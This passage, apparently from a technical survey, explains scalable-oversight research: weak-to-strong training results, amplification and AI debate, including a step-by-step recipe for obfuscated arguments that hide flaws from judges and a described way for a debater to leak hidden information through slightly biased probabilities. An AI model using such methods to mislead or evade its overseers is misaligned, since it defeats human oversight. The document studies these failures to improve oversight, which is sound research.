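If the supervisor scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels but would score 90% if trained on correct labels, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the effect of a wider gap between the two depended on the task.

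| Task | Recovery with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Recovery rose |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% for small gaps, close to zero with the smallest supervisors | Recovery fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Recovery stayed poor |

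The last task is the closest to how developers train assistants, and ordinary weak-to-strong training did worst on it. According to the study, today's reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap. It made results slightly worse when the student was small. In chess, training through two models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, kept accuracy rising where ordinary training had levelled off. The same approach helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in predicting preferences.

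*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a clearer pattern on an image benchmark. The student recovered much of the gap when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the 74% that the student could reach with correct labels, and it recovered steadily less as the supervisor got worse. Weak supervision can sometimes work across a wide gap, but not reliably, so a developer facing a new task can't predict the outcome from the size of the gap alone.

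### Generalisation in place of checking

Weak-to-strong training has no step for checking an answer, whereas the judge in the prime-counting debate can see that 1,001 is not prime and that Alice has therefore lost. The developer hopes that the student has learned what the supervisor meant, but it could equally have learned to predict what the supervisor would say, mistakes included.

Which of these the student learns depends on the kind of mistakes in its supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a weak model's. The student did much better than those labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When they built the student so that it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it gained little. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so the student only had to copy it. Average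 recovery dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra confidence term.

Students may copy their supervisors' errors, which is worrying because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Human mistakes are also often systematic, which makes them easier to learn than random ones. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but the supervisors were small language models, which pretraining had not taught the students to imitate. Pretraining had also exposed the students to human-level answers to many of the tasks, so the results may be too optimistic about knowledge that no human has written down.

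Later theory explains how a student can beat its teacher, but mostly in simple models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) notes that earlier results of this type usually assume the student can represent the correct rule. It finds that the student must be large enough, but that the benefit levels off as the student grows.

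A larger student can't make up for an arbitrarily poor teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the strong model is simply wider than the weak one. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 gives a student error of 0.01, and a teacher error of 0.9 gives 0.81. This matches a lower bound that Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025, so the scaling can't be improved in this setting. The relative improvement is smallest when the teacher is bad, which is when a developer needs it most.

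Training for too long can also destroy the benefit. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that with abundant data the student corrects the teacher's labels early, but further training can make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers one explanation. A student with a limited number of labels can't reproduce its teacher exactly, which can help it. The paper cites large experiments on language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the benefit, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

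Knowing when to stop training is hard without the correct answers. On the language datasets, choosing the stopping point with correct labels gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with the weak labels. Nobody can calculate PGR for a task on which people don't know the right answers, so a failure there could go unnoticed.

### When capability jumps between two rounds

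Suppose a developer replaces a model with one trained on a thousand times as much compute, with no intermediate models. Each method needs a supervisor for the new model's first round of training, and each depends on something that was already true before the jump.

| Method | Supervisor in the first round | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A human with copies of a model | The copies answer subquestions honestly and well enough for the team to guide the new model |
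| Weak-to-strong training | A person or an older model that provides labels | The new model has already learned the intended concept, and the supervisor's errors are hard to copy |
| Debate | A judge, with a copy of the new model as the opponent | The judge can settle the final step of the new arguments |

With amplification, the developer has to choose whether to build the team from copies of the old model or the new one. A team of old copies may be trustworthy but far weaker than the new model. If the new model only imitates that team's answers, much of its ability stays unused until many more rounds have passed. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications will instead turn the team's judgement into a reward for the model to maximise. A much stronger model then has more room to find bad answers that the team approves of. A team of new copies would be strong enough,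 but nobody has yet trained them to answer subquestions honestly. The model that imitates $H$ would also be out of date, because it learned from conversations with weaker assistants.

Weak-to-strong training has to bridge the whole jump through generalisation. One assumption behind Burns and colleagues' alignment plan is a "sufficiently gradual takeoff", in which moderately superhuman models exist for long enough to help solve the rest of the problem. They also suggest that the method might only need to bridge a gap of about four orders of magnitude of effective compute. They do not take these assumptions for granted. A thousandfold jump is within that limit, but the chess results are a reason not to rely on the number alone.

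Debate seems much less exposed to jumps in capability because it doesn't need a trusted earlier model. Both debaters can be copies of the new one. A jump that helps Alice construct better lies also helps Bob refute them, and the judge's part may hardly change. If the prime-counting debate moves from 200-bit to 400-bit numbers, the judge has only 200 more sums to check. Under the assumptions of the 2018 theorem, a developer could skip several generations of models and still get correct answers from optimal play. Amplification would have to build up through the missing levels.

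But the new debaters must also learn to play well at the new level, which the extra compute does not guarantee. Bob must find flaws in arguments far more sophisticated than any he met in training and explain those flaws to the same judge. If the new model learns to mislead the judge before it learns to expose deception, giving both debaters the same weights does not help, because both are better at lying than at refuting lies. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the "training process for debate could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned".

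They also describe how debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. One remedy is to keep opponents from earlier stages of training. After a sudden jump in capability, those opponents are all weaker than the new model, so they can help it remember how to refute old lies but can't teach it to refute new ones.

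## Obfuscated arguments and debaters with limited computation

The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest person could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally able opponent could not find. The opponent could lose despite being certain that the conclusion was false.

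### People in place of the models

The finding came from experiments that began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with human experts standing in for very capable AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If you pay according to how good the answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and wrong answers. The team wanted rules that would reliably lead a layperson to the right answer.

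The debaters knew a good deal of physics. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The early judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse people. One problem is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody could find a convincing explanation of why.

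The goal was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. In the first version, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question or answered it with another question. They also split problems into claims that were individually true but pointed to the wrong answer.

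The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the other objected, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest disagreement. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, they used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice plus the air, whichever helped at the time. The team adopted cross-examination to make debaters commit to one meaning.

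By the end of 2020, debaters also had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next, so that a dishonest debater could not stall forever. The team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

None of these changes fixed a weakness that Barnes found while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the mistake. The rules counted an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in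 it.

### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A few steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which ones, and the argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach one. Bob can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge can't just reject such arguments, because an honest one may look the same. Suppose a conclusion is true, but the case for it is long and a mistake in any of many steps would ruin it. A dishonest opponent can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Checking a few steps is unlikely to tell the two apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and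 so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Otherwise the opponent's failure to find one would be evidence that the argument is sound.

Their recipe for building an obfuscated argument needs no special knowledge of where the truth lies:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
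2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would claim.
3. Check that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if people accept it when it is false.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the new claims.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false answer is easy to defend.

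Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic, which lets us trace the error exactly. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false. To defend "A", she picks another such statement, B, and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". She defends "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement, C. There are now four claims, and still only one is false.

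| What is in fact the case | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies (A implies F), then (A implies F) |

Bob knows that F is false and that one of the four claims must be false. To identify it, he would have to find out whether A is true and then settle B or C, but he can do neither. Alice doesn't know where the error is either. Each further level doubles the number of claims and leaves one of them false, so after 20 levels Bob is looking for one false claim among $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

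If Bob guesses at each level, he arrives at the false claim about once in a million debates, and Alice wins all the others. He would need roughly 730,000 debates for an even chance of catching her once. His chance of success grows only in proportion to the number of errors. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random choice between two halves rules out catching half of the remaining errors. If the argument contained a thousand errors, about one would be left after ten choices. Bob would still have ten choices to make, so he would succeed in about one debate in a thousand.

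Punishing Alice a million times more heavily when she is caught would make up for this if the judge never made mistakes. But a judge who wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand would punish honest and dishonest debaters almost equally often, because false alarms would far outnumber real catches.

The prime-counting debate from the 2018 paper can break down in the same way. Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly only in blocks of a certain size and have good estimates for anything larger. Alice's total for a range of 1,024 blocks is eight too high. At each split, she takes her estimates for the two halves and adds half of the excess to each. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he can't tell which half is further from the truth. The excess in the part he chooses shrinks on average from eight to four to two. After ten splits they reach a single block, which Bob can count,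 but the excess there averages less than 0.01, so Alice's figure is almost certainly correct.

### Halving a number that nobody can factor

The clearest example in the 2020 post is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody had factored it when the post appeared, but it is easy to show that it is not prime.

The number 1,001, which decided the prime-counting debate, shows how this is possible. If 1,001 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing $2^{1000}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 562, so 1,001 is not prime, and we can calculate this without finding its factors, 7, 11 and 13. Computers can run the same kind of test on numbers with hundreds of digits in a fraction of a second, whereas finding the factors of such numbers can be infeasible.

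Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to show that RSA-2048 has no prime factor in that range. She picks a number X in the middle of the range and claims that there is no prime factor up to X and none between X and the square root. If Bob challenges one of these claims, she splits that part of the range again. This continues until they disagree about whether one particular number divides RSA-2048, which the judge can check with a single division.

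With unlimited computation, Bob would name the wrong half every time and reach the factor, as in the prime-counting debate. With limited computation, he knows that one half is wrong but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he would find the smaller factor in about a thousand rounds, so naming the wrong half every time is at least as hard as factoring the number. If he guesses at random instead, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in $2^{1000}$.

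Bob also argues that the number is composite because it fails a primality test, and that there is a proof the test is correct. Alice can answer that she knows the proof contains a mistake but not where it is, which is also Bob's reply to her argument. However far the debaters expand the two arguments, they end at a step that one of them calls correct and the other calls almost certainly correct.

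Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then count against her, while Bob's failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence against him. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof is not very long. The example explains the mechanism, but the case that the problem is serious depends on messier questions where nobody can say how hard a mistake would be to find. Barnes and Christiano note that even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

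### What debaters in polynomial time can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". In MA, which stands for Merlin–Arthur, a powerful but untrusted prover called Merlin gives a written proof to Arthur, who checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins. If the right answer is "yes", some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least two thirds, and if it is "no", he rejects any proof with probability at least two thirds. Repeating the check makes errors as rare as desired. MA is like NP with a randomised checker. Both classes lie inside PSPACE, and many complexity theorists suspect that they are equal.

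This limit exists because the judge can treat Bob's silence as evidence only when Bob would have found a flaw if there had been one. With polynomial time, Bob can check every step of a short enough argument, or sample the steps of an argument that fails only when many of them are wrong. For example, if a false conclusion requires at least a tenth of the steps to be wrong, thirty random checks will miss all the wrong steps at most about 4% of the time. In both cases, Alice could have written out an argument of manageable length for a randomised checker to test.

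One reader of the 2020 post suggested making both debaters write their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can follow, so that each could quote the other's weak passages. This stops the trick only when the whole argument is short enough to write down, so it doesn't handle problems outside MA either.

This undermines much of the claim that debate works however much stronger the debaters are than the judge. Debaters with limited computation can't vouch for an argument tree too large for them to search. The judge can still be far weaker than they are, since an argument with a billion steps is too long for any person but possibly not for an AI system. But the arguments a judge can trust are now limited by how many steps the debaters can work through, and Barnes and Christiano suspect that arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. The extension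 to NEXP by cross-examination fails for the same reason. MA also needs only one prover, so in principle a second debater doesn't let the judge decide any new questions, though it may greatly reduce how much the judge has to read.

The limit may matter in practice. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident in a claim even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. A model that relies on rules of thumb from its training has the same problem. If its concepts don't match the structure of any argument that people can follow, it may answer correctly and still be unable to find the flaw in a human-readable argument against its answer.

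Barnes told Filan that the problem makes debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that developers would need something else to get at everything a model knows. Researchers have since designed protocols that restore some of that power, either by having the debaters write out the full argument or by allowing only arguments that hold up despite small errors.

### Could a judge learn to spot them?

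If obfuscated arguments had some telltale feature, judges could learn to reject them. Barnes and Christiano considered two candidate features and were not satisfied with either.

A debater makes up an obfuscated argument for the debate, so it is never the debater's real reason for holding the view. But honest debaters often can't give their real reasons either. An expert who reached an answer through shortcuts and instinct would have to justify these to the judge or build a longer argument that avoids them.

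The other candidate is that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step being right, but honest arguments can be like this too. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial trees of honest arguments about their physics questions. One had around 30 claims and subclaims with less than half of the tree written out. At the bottom of that tree, the debaters' biggest disagreement was over a claim that one put at about 100% and the other at 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

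They built dishonest arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about a ball on a string and one about a circular train track. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these arguments except by checking every claim. But this is their judgement of their own arguments. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, they said they had not done so systematically.

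The same commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This would work whenever the honest debater can explain what is suspicious, but the explanation may come down to experience, such as a feeling that a certain way of approaching a physics problem tends to get messy. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice something fishy, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge far less capable than the debaters is in that position most of the time, so this defence weakens as the gap grows.

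### How often the problem would arise

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) states that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments, and takes this as a sign that debaters are likely to come to use it in some settings. The OpenAI team did run into the problem while trying to make debate work, but the experimenters had assigned one person to defend a false answer, and in the Bernoulli debate that person was Barnes herself. This shows that a motivated and knowledgeable human can find the strategy, but not that AI systems would discover it in training or that it would beat the other strategies they might learn.

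Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can reliably build obfuscated arguments. They had come up with a number of examples and judged from them that someone with practice could get good at it. She was pessimistic herself but did not think this should necessarily convince other people.

The examples could also understate the danger, since models may be able to use the strategy even if humans are not naturally good at it, as one reply under the 2020 post suggests. Irving wrote in 2025 that studies since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so it means little that they did not report it.

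### The exchange of 2025

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), posted on the AI Alignment Forum in June, presents a new protocol. Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than looking for the flaw in her argument, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice gains almost nothing on average. However, an honest Alice can count on winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

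Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not change anyone's view much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the next version to have a different one, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked her why. He wondered whether she already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the guarantee that an honest debater with a correct answer can win. Even if she did, he thought, the paper would still be important news to most people who had heard of the problem. Or she might have doubted that Bob could produce good estimates with little enough computation in practice.

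Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also reject honest arguments that look the same. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't dispute this, and write that their paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

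The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a solution. A protocol that errs on the side of rejection is useful to a developer who mainly fears rewarding lies. But the 2018 claim was that a weak judge could get the right answer to a huge range of questions. Barnes's objection is the important one for that claim, because the judge will not reach a true answer if the debater defending it cannot win.

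How much is lost depends on which true claims have suitable arguments. When commenter Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without one, Barnes replied that the definition of stability seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She mentioned Christiano's example of translation without parallel texts, where a model might know something without having a compact and stable argument for it. She also acknowledged that such cases may be rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

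She saw another way forward, a protocol for determining whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. With it, the judge could trust the primality proof without trusting the argument that RSA-2048 is prime. It would also cover long arguments that the stability condition excludes. Nobody in the exchange claimed to have such a protocol.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes both have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against. The protocol therefore allows debaters to be much stronger than the judge only if they are similar in strength to each other.

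Both Barnes and Irving wanted better experiments with people. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard of success, such as reaching the right answer very reliably. Pfau proposed a test for how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge can't see, and argue over whether it uses a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

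## Debate in which honesty is cheap

An obfuscated argument works because it contains more claims than the honest debater can search for a flaw. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making the debater who defends an answer write out every step of the reasoning before the opponent chooses what to attack. The protocol only works for questions whose full reasoning both debaters can work through, but the honest debater wins with a modest amount of computation, even if the opponent's is unlimited.

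Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They wanted to spare the honest debater the exponentially long computations of the 2018 model. In their conference slides, they also say that human judgement is noisy and expensive, and that the 2018 model doesn't account for either problem.

### What the definition demands

A debate protocol in this model has three parameters, written $(P_{\text{time}}, V_{\text{time}}, q)$:

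- $P_{\text{time}}$ is the number of steps an honest debater needs.
- $V_{\text{time}}$ is the number of steps the judge needs.
- $q$ is the number of questions the judge puts to a human.

The completeness and soundness conditions are as before, and the limit $P_{\text{time}}$ applies only to the honest debater.

A protocol is *doubly efficient* if both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently. The honest debater's time may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input, and the judge's time at most linearly. The number of human judgements must grow more slowly than the input length, and ideally stays constant. The term comes from work on delegated computation, in which a weak computer delegates a task to a strong, untrusted one and checks the result using much less computation than the task requires.

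The debaters consult the human-judgement oracle by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time, and they may lie about their predictions. The judge consults it by asking people. A training debate therefore needs $q$ human judgements, however much the debaters compute. After training, the debate runs without people, and the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### One faulty line

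The simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the whole computation that leads to her answer, including her prediction of every human judgement it needs.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks whether the named line follows from them, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the line is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

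Suppose a contract with five clauses fails if two or more of them would mislead a careful reader. The second and fourth clauses are misleading, so the contract should fail, but Alice claims that it passes.

| Clause | A careful reader's view | Alice's answer | Alice's running count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Misleading | Misleading | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Fine | Fine | 1 | 1 |
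| 4 | Misleading | Fine | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Fine | Fine | 1 | 2 |

Alice's count is wrong from the fourth clause onwards, but if Bob challenges the count after the fifth clause, he loses, because that count follows correctly from the lines above it. To win, he has to challenge her answer about clause 4. A person then reads that clause and calls it misleading, and Bob wins. If Alice had admitted that clause 4 was misleading but left the count at 1, Bob would have challenged the addition, and the judge could have checked it without asking a person.

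If every line of a computation follows from the earlier ones, the verdict is right, so a false verdict means that at least one line is faulty. Bob can find a faulty line by doing the computation himself and looking for the first line where Alice's version differs. If Alice is honest, every line passes the check, whichever one Bob names. Unlimited computation therefore doesn't help either debater lie successfully.

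If the computation takes $T$ steps and a question to a human is at most $\ell$ bits long, the honest debaters need $O(T \log T)$ steps and the judge needs $O(\ell \log T)$, where $O$ hides constant factors. The logarithm comes from keeping track of positions; for example, naming one line out of 10,000 takes 14 bits. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements. A contract with 10,000 clauses therefore takes no more human reading than one with five, if the clauses are equally long.

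Barnes and Christiano had seen little value in writing out the arguments in full. With enough computation to do that, they argued, developers could skip the debate and use a model trained to imitate a human to check every line of both arguments. But a checker that wrongly rejects one line in a thousand would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 lines, and someone would have to sort them out. In the debate, a person checks only one line, chosen by an opponent that loses if the line is sound.

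### The memory a computation needs

In the transcript protocol, the judge skips almost all of the debate, which the formal definition permits only as part of cross-examination. For debates without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reuse the halving method from the PSPACE proof, in which Alice states what the computation's memory holds halfway through.

The theorem covers any problem that a computation with access to human judgements can solve in time $T$ and space $S$, where space is the amount of memory the computation uses. The honest debaters need $O(T \log T)$ steps, the judge needs $O(S \log T)$, and the number of human judgements is again constant.

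For a computation of a million steps that uses 1,000 bits of memory, the judge checks about 20 memory states, or 20,000 bits. An honest Alice runs the computation once, and an honest Bob does at most about twice that work. In the PSPACE proof, the computation could run for exponentially many steps.

How much reading the judge saves depends on the task. Counting misleading clauses requires little memory, since the computation only has to keep track of the count and its place in the contract. Checking that no clause contradicts any other may require holding the whole contract in memory, and the judge would then have to read about a contract's length of text at every halving. With a full transcript, the judge reads only the two clauses in dispute.

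*Debate is efficient with your time* describes a similar tradeoff for circuits. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, but the debate is about a million bits long. If the gates form a thousand layers, the debaters can instead trace one path from the output down to the input, and the judge reads up to 1,001 bits.

### Plans that the debater proposes

The theorems so far assume that somebody has specified the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher could specify each step, such as searching the literature, discarding studies with clear methodological flaws, and running a particular statistical model. Alice would then carry out the steps and quote the text that justifies each decision.

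The researcher could also ask Alice to propose the plan and defend it. In this version, Alice first states a solution, called a *witness*, and the debate is about the computation that checks it. The definition gives the honest debaters the witness, so the time limit covers only the debate. Finding a good plan may take far longer than defending it, and the theorem does not bound the search time.

This extension covers problems whose solutions people could verify by reading a long enough argument. Debaters restricted to polynomial time can handle no broader class than this, because of a limit that Barnes and Christiano identified. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues that it will have the desired outcome.

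### When people give different answers

Three in four experts might say yes when asked whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the answer to such a question as a draw from a distribution, in which the judge picks a person at random and takes their answer. Alice therefore has to state a probability rather than a single correct answer.

The debate now goes through the computation one step at a time.

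1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes", given everything so far. For the flawed study, she says 0.75.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the debate continues as though the answer were "yes". Otherwise it continues with "no".
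4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her figure.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, its final answer is the verdict.

The sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't steer the draw.

The difficulty is that Alice's probabilities can each be slightly off in a way the judge can't detect, and over a long computation these errors can add up to a wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation $M$ to be *$K$-Lipschitz*. If $\mathcal{O}$ stands for the real human answers and $\mathcal{O}'$ for any slightly different ones, then

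$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \max_z \left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|$$

for every input $x$. If no answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the verdict's probability shifts by less than $K$ points.

In their example, the average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers barely moves if each person has a 0.1% chance of switching answers. But if the question is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, the same change makes the result wrong about 43% of the time. The sensitivity of a majority vote depends on how evenly opinion is split. Among 1,000 voters, $K$ is about 25 if the split is even but below 3 if 90% agree.

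The honest debater needs $O(K^2 T\log T)$ steps, the judge needs $O(K^2 + \ell \log T)$ steps, and the protocol uses $O(K^2)$ human judgements. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates would raise this to about 99%. The protocol saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

A constant number of human judgments can still be very large. With $K = 1$, the judge in the published protocol asks roughly 20 million people when Bob stops the debate, because the check must detect differences of 1 in 600. The proof leaves a lot of slack, and a tighter one could reduce the number considerably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with different constants. Any version still has to measure how people's opinions divide, which takes far more than one answer.

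The condition also rules out the most direct way to judge the contract that motivates the paper, which is to have one reader judge each of 10,000 clauses and reject the contract after a single objection. $K$ is then close to 10,000. Even if every clause is fine, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken objection to each would lead to rejection about 63% of the time. Using a panel of readers for each clause helps only where readers largely agree.

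Even when the verdict is right, the tolerance leaves Alice some freedom, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines how she could use it in this protocol. She could shift her probabilities slightly one way if some unrelated fact is true and the other way if it is false. Each report would still pass the check and she would still win, but the transcript would gradually reveal the fact. The information leaked grows in proportion to the number of rounds and with the square of the bias, until the fact is fully revealed. An additional check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds reduces the leak but does not eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

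### What the honest debater gains and gives up

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Unlimited | Polynomial | Up to polynomially many |
| Halving | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | Constant |
| Full transcript | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(\ell\log T)$ | Constant |
| Varying human answers | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+\ell\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

These protocols work however much stronger one debater is than the other, whereas the 2018 paper had to assume the two were roughly matched. The judge can also be much weaker than the debaters, since a person who could never read a billion-step argument can still settle a dispute about one step.

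The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude problems that need exponentially long arguments. If PSPACE is as large as theorists believe, these include most of the problems that made the 2018 theorem striking. The honest debater must write out the whole human-checkable argument, or at least run through all of it. The debaters must also predict human answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough, and what happens when people systematically give wrong answers.

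### Short for the model, long for people

In these theorems, $T$ measures the length of the human-checkable argument, even if the model reached its answer by a much shorter route. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, discuss how large this difference in length can be.

They first consider the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into steps a person could judge. They reply with the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so a human version of the AI's reasoning should be at most polynomially longer.

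Polynomial growth can still make a debate too long to run. If the human-checkable version of a $t$-step argument has $t^{100}$ steps, a ten-step argument becomes $10^{100}$ steps long. Even cubic growth is a problem. It turns 10,000 steps into a trillion, and a debater that writes 10,000 steps a second would need about three years for one debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a human-checkable argument as long as a model's entire training data, while the shortcut the model learned from that data takes only about the hundredth root of that many steps.

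The reply also leaves open what kind of argument the long version would be. A person could in principle follow the arithmetic inside a neural network one multiplication at a time. This would confirm that the network produced its answer, but a judge who wants to know whether the answer is true needs an argument about the subject of the question.

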